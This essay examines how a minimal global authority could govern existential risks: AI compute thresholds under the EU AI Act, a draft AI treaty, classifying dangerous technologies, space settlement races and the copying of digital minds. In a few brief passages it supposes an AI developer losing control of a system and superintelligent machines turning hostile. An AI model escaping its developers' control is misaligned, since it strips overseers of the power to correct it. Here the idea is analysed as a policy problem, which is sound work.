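Anthropic has voluntarily postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve its successors. In the invented example, a 14-day wait would reduce sixteenfold growth only to about thirteenfold. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders saw neither the original training date nor any proof of the delay, and that the company alone decides when it has done enough. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, calls the company's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and argues that its strategy of leading by example also encourages others to race. Amodei agrees that voluntary measures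 are not enough, which is why he wants a law. A few hours after his essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become.

In early December 2026, all of this still rested on voluntary steps and proposals for national law. No federal law obliges American developers to report safety incidents to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The accord that leading companies signed with the White House in September doesn't require it either. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Congress may then become more receptive to the proposals.

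The main result between states so far is a channel through which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other. It doesn't let either country inspect or stop anything. Amodei hopes for more cooperation with China on safety, but he also wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Those export controls already cap a rival's compute, and one great power imposes them on another without any authority above them both.

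## Who decides which technologies are dangerous

Even an authority with a narrow mandate needs someone to decide what the mandate covers. For example, someone must judge whether a new training method weakens a cap on compute, or whether a gene-editing tool is a step towards an engineered plague. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 divided atomic work into safe and dangerous kinds, and predicted that new discoveries would move the line. That division covered one industry, but a singleton that blocks any existential threat would have to judge technologies in every field.

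### Why the ruling can reach any field

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought useful and harmful techniques lay too close together for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". In one of Nielsen's examples, researchers trying to make mice infertile for pest control accidentally made mousepox far deadlier, which raised the fear that somebody might do the same to smallpox. A classifier (the person or body that rules on what is dangerous) would have had little reason to look at their work beforehand.

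Nielsen adds that how dangerous a discovery is depends on the circumstances. A germ that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is immune, and long-range missiles are less dangerous if a good missile shield already exists. A ruling can therefore go out of date even though the technology stays the same, so whoever classifies technologies has to track defences as well as threats.

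He also thinks there may be cheap and simple ways to cause a catastrophe that no defence could stop. Suppressing the branches of science that lead to them might then be the only protection. His extreme example is an easy way to make a large black hole on Earth, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He finds self-replicating machines that spread out of control more plausible.

### Lists

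The simplest way to limit the classifier is to write a fixed list of banned technologies. A 1995 protocol, for example, bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Anyone can read such a list, and an enforcer cannot easily stretch it to cover other technologies.

A fixed list of dangerous technologies cannot include what nobody has thought of, and it encourages people to work around it. Makers of illegal drugs have long sold slightly altered versions of banned substances. Scher and colleagues foresee the same problem with AI, since researchers might pursue superintelligence by some other method if the treaty restricted only machine learning. They therefore define AI broadly, but admit that their definition may cover things it shouldn't, such as spellcheckers.

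An expert body can keep a list up to date, but governments rarely let experts make the final decision. Under the UN drug treaties, World Health Organization experts recommend changes and a commission of 53 states votes on them. In January 2019 the experts recommended removing cannabis from the most restrictive category. The commission agreed in December 2020, by 27 votes to 25.

A list can also name what is allowed, as the treaty of Scher and colleagues does with its approved training methods. This handles new methods much better, because they are illegal until somebody has examined them. But it also requires every inventor in the field to get permission.

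### Chemical weapons and the question of purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, combines lists with a general rule. Its three lists, called schedules, name chemicals and families of chemicals. Schedule 1 covers those with little peaceful use, such as sarin, and a state may hold no more than a tonne of them in total for purposes like medical research. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a gas that killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used in large amounts to make plastics. The schedules largely determine what states must declare and which sites inspectors visit.

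The ban covers much more than the scheduled chemicals. Any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has types and amounts that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Chlorine is not on any schedule, and waterworks around the world use it, but using it as a weapon violates the ban. International inspectors concluded that it was the likely weapon in several attacks in Syria.

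Under the criterion, the treaty also covers newly invented chemical weapons that its schedules do not yet list. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not on the schedules. The member states added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal under the criterion, so the delay affected only declarations and routine inspections.

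The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose, which is probably the best existing answer to the problem of unknown technologies. One weakness is that purposes can be disputed. The convention permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and in 2002 Russian forces ending a siege in a Moscow theatre used a gas that killed more than a hundred hostages. The member states did not decide until 2021 that police could not lawfully spray chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

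The other weakness is that a test of purpose works only for technologies whose danger comes from people who intend harm. It would not have covered the mousepox experiment, whose purpose was innocent, and it would not cover an AI developer who sincerely wants to cure cancer but loses control of the system. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission is assumed to be aiming at superintelligence. Inspectors then don't have to determine intent, but the test depends on where the limits are set.

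### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026). The Commission, the EU's executive, can also put a model below that threshold in this class, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but they may still sell the models.

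The 10^25 figure dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission can change the number on its own through a type of secondary law called a delegated act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February put a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The EU's first substantive amendment of the Act took effect on 27 July and left the threshold at 10^25. It delayed many other duties but not those on general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains.

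*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically, since the Act has no formula that adjusts it automatically. Raising it makes sense if its purpose is to identify the few leading models, which keep growing. It makes little sense if the purpose is to identify models that could do serious harm, because a model does not become safer when a competitor builds a bigger one. The law leans towards the first purpose. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out. An authority guarding against extinction would need a fixed standard of danger.

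Any single compute threshold will also miss some dangerous models. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the limit. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway. More generally, *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that no existing threshold counts the computing a model does after training, while it answers questions. A model that reasons at length or tries many answers might need only 10^24 operations of training to gain an ability that would take 10^26 in a model that answers in one pass.

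A low compute threshold catches more of the dangerous models but also far more harmless ones. The Commission uses a separate threshold to decide which models count as general-purpose. It first suggested 10^22 operations, according to the law firm Freshfields, and later settled on 10^23. The Stack reported in 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had found at least 201 models at that level and another 126 that might qualify. The Commission treats the threshold as a guide, so a large model that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose.

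People who want an outright ban on large training runs disagree about where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them specify a limit, and these range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

### Ten ruinous technologies in ten thousand

Even a very good reviewer would make many mistakes if ruinous technologies are rare. Suppose that people invent 10,000 technologies, of which 10 are ruinous, and that a reviewer catches 99 per cent of the ruinous ones and correctly clears 95 per cent of the rest. The reviewer would wrongly flag about 500 technologies while catching about 10 ruinous ones.

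The reviewer wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the 9,990 harmless technologies, or about 500, and correctly blocks an average of 9.9 of the ten ruinous ones. Only about 2 per cent of the blocked technologies are therefore ruinous. The chance of catching all ten is 0.99^10, or about 90.4 per cent, so the chance of missing at least one is almost 10 per cent.

Adding reviewers changes these numbers in ways that depend on how their votes are combined. The table assumes that each reviewer is as accurate as the first and that they make mistakes independently.

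| Rule for blocking | Harmless technologies blocked | Share of blocked technologies that are ruinous | Chance of missing at least one ruinous technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer objects | 500 | 2% | 9.6% |
| Either of two objects | 974 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Both of two object | 25 | 28% | 18% |
| At least two of three object | 72 | 12% | 0.3% |

If a ban requires two reviewers to object, the second reviewer can lift bans but never impose them. This rule allows nearly all harmless inventions, but it almost doubles the chance of allowing a ruinous one compared with a single reviewer. Three reviewers who decide by majority make fewer mistakes of both kinds than one reviewer does. But this depends on their mistakes being independent, and experts who trained in the same departments and read the same journals will tend to miss the same things.

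The accuracy figures are also generous, because nobody could measure them. If the authority blocks a harmless technology, nobody finds out that it was harmless, so the reviewer never learns from the mistake. If it clears a ruinous one, the damage may leave no chance to apply the lesson. The number of ruinous technologies is just as uncertain. If there were only one in 10,000, about 0.2 per cent of the blocked technologies would be ruinous. If there were none, the authority would block 500 useful technologies without preventing any harm, and would probably believe it was doing well.

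The harm from the 500 mistakes depends on what blocking means. Under the AI Act, a company whose product is wrongly classified has to do paperwork and some testing. Under a permanent ban, people could lose 500 inventions, including some of the most useful if von Neumann was right that the most useful techniques tend to be the most destabilising. A temporary hold for closer review would do less harm but would need many more reviewers. The EU unit that evaluates AI models has 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team that size reviewing 10,000 technologies over a decade would have about nine person-days for each.

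### Where to put the classifier

An enforcer that decides for itself which technologies are dangerous can act within hours and keep the details of a dangerous discovery secret, but outsiders then cannot check its decisions. The enforcer also has reason to read its mandate broadly, since every technology it calls dangerous adds to its powers. People will also blame it for a disaster but not for blocking an invention they never saw.

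A separate court or expert panel has less reason than the enforcer to widen the mandate, because it would not gain the extra budget or inspectors. But it is slower and relies on others for information, so if the enforcer holds all the evidence, the panel may approve whatever comes before it. The American court that authorises secret surveillance usually hears only the government's side, and it has approved the great majority of requests. A panel would need its own scientists, and perhaps an advocate to argue that the technology is harmless.

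Letting states decide by supermajority makes the mandate hardest to widen. If a ruling needed two-thirds of the chemical convention's 193 members, 65 of them could block it. States would probably use such votes to protect technologies they valued. Secrecy would be almost impossible, because every government would have to learn about the danger before voting, including any that might want to exploit it. The vote might also take months or years. That delay is tolerable when a general rule already covers the new weapon, as it did after Salisbury, but not when someone has just published instructions for making a plague in a blog post.

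Most real designs mix these arrangements. In the EU, the Commission amends the threshold, designates models and, through its AI Office, enforces the rules. The European Parliament or the member governments can block a change to the threshold, and companies can go to court. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The experts can warn about a model but cannot classify it.

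Scher and colleagues separate classification from enforcement more clearly. A Research Controls division, with a representative from every member state, would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which states must monitor, and "prohibited" work, which they must stop. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could move the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. The body could therefore act quickly but could not permanently widen its mandate on its own. However, either country could let a necessary ban expire because its own laboratories were doing the research.

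In a singleton, the division would have to be internal, because no outside state could enforce anything against it. The emergency rule could still work in much the same way. The enforcer could stop a project for thirty days, and only an independent panel could extend the ban.

### Whether classifying amounts to controlling science

Some would say that a body able to call any technology dangerous already controls science, whatever its formal mandate. The American government came close to this with atomic energy. Under a 1946 law, information about making atomic weapons or fissionable material is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen, unless officials release it. No court has finally settled whether this "born secret" doctrine is constitutional. The government also treated encryption as a munition until 1996, so mathematicians who had never worked on a weapon could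 find that their subject was a matter of national security. Scher and colleagues mention hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography.

Yet most of science carried on as before, including most of physics and mathematics. The chemical convention potentially covers every toxic substance, but few chemists need permission to do an experiment. The AI Act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this exemption survived the July amendment. The power to classify therefore doesn't by itself give general control of science. It comes close when researchers must also submit their work before they begin, and when anything the classifier has not yet examined is forbidden.

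But these lenient systems can tolerate some failures. An authority that could not tolerate a single one would have to examine research before anyone published it, perhaps before anyone did it, because a published recipe cannot be taken back. It would also have to cover every field that might produce such a recipe, and the mousepox case suggests that nobody knows which fields those are. The authority can limit its review to a small area of research for known dangers like smallpox or uranium, but the claim about general control is largely right for dangers nobody has discovered yet.

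AI lies in between, because people know roughly which research to worry about but not where it stops. Scher and colleagues want narrow restrictions, but would allow other approaches to be added if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence, such as AI that imitates the brain or research that maps its wiring. Their draft would ban teaching or publishing prohibited research as well as doing it. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, that the main AI conferences draw about 70,000 people, and that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Whoever classifies the research would decide which of these groups the restrictions affected.

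## Whether space settlement can be left uncontrolled

A singleton that controlled every dangerous technology on Earth could still lose its position if people left Earth. Under Bostrom's definition, the first independent settlement within reach of Earth would end the singleton. How much that matters depends on what the settlers could do to Earth and what they would do with the rest of space.

### Why the fastest settlers win

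The worry about what free settlers would do with space comes from a model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998). Hanson was trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. In the model, a ship called a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star with useful resources, and starts a colony. The colony grows for a while and then spends its wealth on new seeds, some of which survive the journey to other oases.

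Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first, and he ignores the resources needed to defend it afterwards. He also assumes that colonists have varied values, that colonies are free to act on them, and that settlement goes on long enough for small differences in speed to add up.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new colony can launch one seed and that the number it can launch doubles every ten years. One seed in a hundred survives, and each flight covers ten light years in twenty years. A colony that waits a century launches 1,024 seeds, of which about ten arrive. A colony that waits 70 years launches 128, of which one or two arrive. The lineage that launches earlier still replaces itself, and each of its steps takes 90 years instead of 120. After 12,000 years it is over 300 light years ahead, and it has taken the empty oases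 along the way.

At the leading edge, an average of one seed per colony survives. If more survived, some colonists could leave earlier or fly farther without dying out, and they would pull ahead until the average fell back to one. In the example, the patient colony could have launched the same 128 seeds in its hundredth year and kept seven-eighths of its wealth to live on, while the hasty colony kept nothing. Frontier colonies would also spend heavily on tougher seeds. Hanson calculates that a million seeds are worth as much as a trillion that penetrate only half as well.

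Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Resources that cannot support rapid growth stay unused, so the race would not consume everything Bostrom hopes a singleton could save. Slower settlers might use the remainder, and Hanson says leaving them out is perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis.

His result also depends on selection acting over many generations of colonies. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts his short hops with long-range settlement, which has few generations and uses limited resources. According to *Relativistic Colonization*, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013) that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every galaxy within reach. They estimated that about six hours of the Sun's output would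 power the launches, hence the title. Under this plan, the instructions in the first probes would matter far more than competition among their descendants.

A post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) describes a hypothetical competition between "Eudaimonians", who fill star systems with happy people, and "Locusts", who only want to expand. The Eudaimonians might lose little if they settled first and lived well afterwards, because stars would still have nearly all their fuel after a few thousand years. But they would have to match the Locusts' speed in the meantime and pass their values on intact.

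Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome of space settlement depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial era. If he is right, a singleton might need to control only the beginning of settlement.

### Bostrom's two remedies

A singleton can permit experiments on Earth because it can step in later, but it usually can't do that across interstellar distances. If a colony ten light years away turned hostile, the news would take ten years to reach Earth, and ships traveling at half the speed of light would take another twenty to arrive. A colony that doubled its capability every year would by then be a billion times stronger. The singleton therefore needs its controls in place before the settlers leave.

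In a footnote to his 2004 paper, Bostrom suggests two ways to do this. The singleton could postpone wide settlement until it had the technology to keep itself stable. It could also ensure that every colonizer fundamentally wants to obey its basic laws, one of which would require colonizers to create only descendants who share that desire. As technology improved, the laws would require stricter checks, so that the probability of defection would approach zero.

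Even if a new colony's chance of defecting approaches zero, the number of defectors can keep growing, because the number of colonies grows too. If each colony founds ten more and each new colony has a one in 1,000 chance of defecting, about 111 colonies will have defected, on average, after five generations. If that chance halved every generation, the number of new defectors would still grow fivefold each time. To expect fewer than one defector in a galaxy of a hundred billion colonies, the average chance must be below one in a hundred billion.

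Computers might copy a probe's instructions that accurately. But colonists would also learn and change unpredictably, which is why Bostrom did not want to rely on prevention at home. Space settlement would rely almost entirely on prevention, though the obedient colonies around a defector could help contain it if they were not much weaker.

Postponement requires less global control than the other remedy, at least at first. Rocket launches are easy to detect, and few people would notice a ban on leaving the solar system. Waiting would also lose little. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that the expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year, so a thousand-year delay would lose about one in five million.

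But someone must decide when a delay ends. A singleton could keep judging that its control technology wasn't ready, and settlers who wanted to escape it would have nowhere to go. If factories in space became common, the singleton would also have to inspect them all, because any of them might be building a starship.

Built-in obedience would require few laws, and people who stayed home might never notice it. For the colonists, though, it would be about as intrusive as a rule can be, since the singleton would be choosing one of the deepest desires they and their children have. This matters less if the colonizers are unconscious machines, because building obedience into them would be ordinary programming. A singleton that sent only machines, with a short list of laws against attacking or racing other colonies, could still be called minimal. That description would be harder to defend if humans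 wanted to go.

### Whether distance makes colonies harmless

Neither remedy is necessary if colonies cannot hurt one another much. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who says he is not a physicist, imagines a war between two mature civilisations, one in the Milky Way and one in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. Assuming that nobody can travel faster than light, he concludes that an attacker would have to use far more energy than a defender and would probably lose more than it could gain by conquest.

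The attacker's best weapon against fixed targets would be an enormous laser, whose beam arrives without warning. But Wiblin, a presenter for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains in a transcript about Millidge's essay that an attacker 2.5 million light years away would be aiming at where things were 2.5 million years ago. The beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so anything that moved unpredictably would be almost impossible to hit. Projectiles can steer on the way, but one travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light would arrive more than 270,000 years after the light from its launch, and the defenders would only have to nudge it off course.

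Invasion ships also have to carry the fuel to slow down at their destination, as Millidge points out in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). If braking uses nine tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrives, the attacker has to accelerate ten tonnes instead of one.

Millidge allows for attackers who hate the defender enough to attack regardless of what they would lose, and for first strikes that need few resources to destroy a young civilisation, which every colony is at first. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, guesses that a developed star system could defend itself with a fifth of the energy its attacker used. But Stone expects fighting over a newly reached system to favour the attacker, perhaps for about twenty years, until the settlers have built many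 solar collectors.

Distance gives much less protection inside the solar system. A signal from Mars takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Earth, and settlers could use asteroids as weapons, as Sagan feared. Even for orbits near Earth, analysts disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that recent advances favour the attacker and make conflict more likely. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that networks of thousands of satellites are shifting the advantage to the defender. Easy defence also does not solve the problem of Hanson's settlers, who race for stars that nobody is defending.

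### Whether expansion itself is the danger

Deudney, who proposed mutual restraint between states as an alternative to a world state, doubts that people should settle space in the foreseeable future. In *Dark Skies* (2020) he points out that the main military result of the space age has been the ballistic missile, which crosses space to deliver nuclear weapons in about half an hour. He expects colonies to bring wars between worlds and weapons made from asteroids. Colonists might eventually evolve into separate species with little sympathy for one another. He also fears that whoever controlled the space around Earth could rule everybody below, which would be a singleton of the worst kind.

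The philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, made a similar argument in 2018 about the further future. Torres thought that scattered civilisations would distrust one another, and that no central power could keep the peace because messages and warships would take too long to arrive. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply in the same journal, accepts that people should take the risk of vast suffering seriously but calls this "Hobbesian picture" largely flawed. It argues that delaying or preventing settlement because of such concerns is more dangerous.

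The usual argument for settlement is that a disaster on one planet would spare the others. *Space settlement and the time of perils* extends this to hostile superintelligent machines. Some settlements might cut off all communication, and if there were enough of them, only a minority would have to survive for humanity to continue. Their isolation would also protect them from a bad singleton, which is a reason to let some settlers leave without any controls.

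But isolation would not protect against a disaster that spreads by itself. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, lists self-replicating machines, strange matter (a hypothetical substance that converts ordinary matter into itself) and vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered physics expands at the speed of light. If each settled star system had a one in a million chance of starting such a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 10 per cent with 100,000 systems and practically 100 per cent with a billion.

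That calculation assumes the disasters are possible, but nobody knows whether people could ever cause vacuum decay. Stone is about 60 per cent sure that some dangers of this kind are real and inevitable under some patterns of expansion, and thinks most effective altruists would say about 25 per cent. A well-defended system could probably deal with self-replicating machines, but no defence would work against a vacuum decay bubble that arrived at the same time as the first sign of it.

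### The race for the Sun

A singleton could lose control long before anyone reached another star. *How to make the future better* says one reason to take space governance seriously is the danger that one country or company will seize the solar system's unclaimed resources. A Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, would receive roughly twenty billion times the power people use today if it caught a thousandth of the Sun's light.

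Because collectors can power the mining that supplies more collectors, a swarm grows slowly at first and then very fast. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* reports that in Armstrong and Sandberg's construction plan, 99 per cent of the material comes in the last 4 years of a 31-year programme. Stone estimates that a rival who started four years late would have to invest 80 times as much as the leader had to catch up, or 40 billion dollars if the leader had spent 500 million. Stone suggests that the leader might pass for an asteroid mining company for years, but is only about 20 per cent sure that this would work.

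One commenter on the post objected that anybody able to build such factories in space could also build them on Earth, so no serious competitor would wait four years to start. Another observed that most of the technology doesn't exist, and that developing it would take a larger effort than the Apollo programme and be hard to hide. Stone expects competition on Earth to settle more of the long-term future (about 70 per cent) than competition for the Sun (about 30 per cent).

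Even so, a singleton confined to Earth is not safe. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that a defensive AI must command enough resources to beat any weapon an opponent could build with the resources of space. The same applies to any enforcer, so if others are allowed to industrialise the solar system, a minimal singleton has to stop them from taking most of it or take a large share itself.

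### What the Outer Space Treaty settles

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is the main law on these matters, and over a hundred states have joined it. It bars nations from appropriating outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, using it or occupying it. States may not build military bases on celestial bodies or put weapons of mass destruction there or in orbit. They must also authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so a private colony would still answer to some government on Earth.

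The treaty expressly leaves all states free to explore and use space, so an editorial in the Taipei Times (2026) goes too far in describing it as a ban on state exploitation of the heavens. The editorial is right that the treaty is vague on private claims, since it does not specify whether a company owns the metal it extracts from an asteroid. Under an American law of 2015, the company does own it. The Artemis Accords, which the United States began in 2020 and more than fifty countries have signed, state that extraction is not in itself appropriation.

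The Outer Space Treaty does not limit how much of the Sun's light anyone may collect. One could argue that a swarm of solar collectors dense enough to block everyone else's sunlight appropriates space by occupying it, which the treaty bans, but no court has considered the question. The treaty has no inspectorate or penalties, and a member can leave on a year's notice. It also does not forbid a colony from declaring independence, and the new state might not be bound by it.

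States might agree to something stronger. *Global Space Futures 2050* (2023) thinks this unlikely while relations with Russia and China are so poor, but notes that the Cold War powers managed to write the 1967 treaty. The Space Review also considers fundamental change unlikely, and expects governments to remain responsible for what happens in space. According to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, competition in space, or even uncertainty about who is liable for damage, could make war between great powers more likely.

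### The least control that would be enough

If defence takes few resources, a singleton could stop governing colonies once they were able to defend themselves, though it might then no longer be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. Until then, it would need to stop anyone from monopolising the Sun, share out the first claims to other systems, and protect each new colony. Sharing out the claims would matter a great deal, because whoever reaches a system first will probably keep it. A rule against arriving at an allotted star before its owner would also remove the reward for speed that drives Hanson's race, although the singleton would have to send machines ahead to enforce it at the frontier.

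If attacks took few resources, the singleton would need far more control. It could not allow any independent colony within striking distance, so it would have to inspect every settlement in the solar system and keep forces close enough to respond in time. Beyond the solar system, it could send only colonizers whose obedience it had already verified, or send nobody. People who stayed on Earth might still live under very little control.

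The solar system may favour attack while the distances between stars favour defence. In that case the singleton could police the solar system and give up control of colonies around other stars, as long as it prevented surprise attacks on young ones. This would fail only if a single distant colony could start something like vacuum decay. The singleton would then have to control every colony for as long as it existed, however easy ordinary defence was, or keep everyone at home.

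## Whether the copying of digital minds must be regulated

Settlers need years to build ships and reach another star, but digital minds could multiply as fast as factories built computers to run them, and every copy would start as a trained adult. Nobody has made an upload yet, and people disagree about whether any AI system has experiences. In a 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that digital minds would exist by 2030 and a 65 per cent chance by 2100. Many expected rapid growth afterwards, so that within a decade digital minds might have as much capacity for welfare as billions of humans.

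Bostrom's 2004 argument for a singleton is mainly about digital minds. He worries more about which kinds would survive than about how many there would be.

### Which minds would multiply

Most people today do not try to have as many descendants as possible. Few men, for example, donate sperm at every opportunity. Bostrom thinks this may be temporary, because selection could come to favour people who want large families. Humans reproduce slowly, so this would take many generations, but selection would work much faster on minds that copy themselves.

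Suppose that 999 uploads in every thousand keep some time for friends, music and rest, and copy themselves every two months. The remaining one does nothing but work, and can afford to copy itself every month. The two groups would be about the same size after 20 months. After 40 months the workers would outnumber the others by about a thousand to one.

Bostrom calls minds that keep such pursuits hobbyists. They might lose everything they own to more efficient competitors, or they might keep their property but become a tiny part of the population. Bostrom would still call the second outcome a disaster, because the workers would be using matter and energy that could have supported better lives.

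Play and art might survive if they were useful as advertisements. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow and carry it, and much human display may work the same way. Bostrom doubts that this would protect digital minds. Many displays in nature attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying do not need. Auditors could also examine a mind directly, which might take fewer resources than judging it by its play or art.

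Bostrom sees another obstacle to keeping out unwanted kinds of mind, besides the difficulty of predicting which kinds will arise. Some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if it helped them spread, and he sees no ethical way to remove them. He would therefore change the conditions under which minds reproduce, so that those with hobbies did well. He thinks this needs a singleton, because a country that tried it alone might abandon the policy as soon as it foresaw that it would fall behind.

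This argument depends on evolution heading in a bad direction by default. Bostrom says there is no strong reason to believe that it is, or that it isn't.

### How copies could outrun resources

A million copies that doubled every month would number more than eight billion after 13 months, about as many as there are people now. Expansion into space could not keep up with such growth for long. Even if settlers moved outwards in all directions at the speed of light, their territory would grow only with the cube of time. Between the hundredth year and the ten-thousandth, it would become a million times larger, while a population that doubled only once a century would grow by a factor of about 6 × 10^29.

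Copies could not outnumber the computers available to run them, so population pressure would lead to poverty. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) gives the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who is willing to make a copy whenever the copy would earn enough to find life worth living. A lender pays for the new computer, and the copy repays the loan out of her wages. If even a few lawyers think this way, they will keep copying until pay falls to the lowest wage that any of them accepts. Many other lawyers will lose their jobs, and a large share of those still working will be copies of one person.

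Voluntary restraint in copying is a poor defence, because a few exceptions are enough to undo it. In 1798, the economist Thomas Malthus popularised the old idea that population growth holds wages near subsistence. A post on Econlib calls his model "a colossal failure" for biological humans, but accepts that it would apply once people could copy minds like software.

### Taxes, limits on ownership and bans

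The mildest of Bostrom's remedies is to tax outsourcing and subsidise hobbyists. Uploads would still hire specialised modules for the tasks where these saved the most, and the tax could rise until hobbyists were secure. He gives three reasons why the market would not protect hobbyists on its own. More efficient minds might rob them or lobby for laws that favoured their own kind. Hobbyists' values might also change over time. The hobbyists' survival is a public good, so even people who wanted it would leave others to pay for it.

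A more intrusive remedy is to restrict what some kinds of agent may own, so that unconscious but very productive systems could not buy up the computers that other minds need. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, for different reasons, would bar all AI systems from owning property. That rule would also deny property to any conscious digital minds, which Bostrom would want to protect.

The most drastic remedy is a ban on creating the most dangerous types of digital minds, such as those with psychopathic tendencies or values hostile to humans. Such a ban would have to prevent nearly all evasion, because the number of these minds could double in days, whereas a tax can work despite some evasion because it only has to make outsourcing less profitable.

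All of these would require the singleton to tell one kind of mind from another, and there is no accepted test for consciousness. An upload that had outsourced nearly all its mental functions would presumably still claim to be conscious if that lowered its taxes. The tax office might therefore have to examine how minds work, including those that had broken no law.

Bostrom's claim that a singleton could be minimalist might still be true for biological humans, who might notice only that their taxes paid for some unusual subsidies. It would be less true for digital minds, whose government would inspect their thinking, charge them for thinking in some ways, and perhaps forbid them from creating some kinds of offspring. If most of the population were digital, a singleton with only one function would interfere heavily with most of its subjects. It could interfere less if digital minds needed large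 data centres, since inspectors could then watch the buildings and check minds only when somebody created a new type.

Hanson thinks enforcement would be much harsher than that. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, he imagines that an "em", his word for an emulated brain, costs 10 dollars a year to run but earns 100 because the law limits copying. Anyone who steals a copy and secretly forces it to work then gains 90 dollars a year. He compares this to sixteenth-century Russia, when land became plentiful and landowners forced peasants to stay instead of paying them more. Finding the hidden ems might require officials to keep inspecting every object that could contain a computer. Hanson would rather let wages fall until slavery was no longer profitable.

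A tax on copies would have much the same flaw, since hidden copies would escape it. Limiting evasion would require a small tax or many inspectors. But Hanson's solution protects ems from slavery only by making sure that free ems earn little more than slaves would cost.

### Rules that a country could make alone

Copying would cause trouble even if no valuable kind of mind died out. Suppose a country pays each of its 100 million people 10,000 dollars a year, and a million digital minds there double in number every month. If the digital minds can vote, they will outnumber the human voters after seven months. After 17 months there will be 131 billion of them, and an equal share of the same budget will be less than eight dollars a year.

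Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss both problems in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* and suggest asking what we would do if humans had the same abilities. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, states would probably limit births. Parents might have to deposit enough money to support each child, or apply for a permit under a quota. If people could duplicate themselves as adults, they might have to share their vote with their copies. Rules like these need not discriminate unfairly against digital minds if we would accept them for ourselves.

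A limit on the number of digital minds would reduce the claims of a large population whose interests together outweigh ours, but it would do nothing about the claims of a single mind that gains more from each resource than any human could. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate these two cases.

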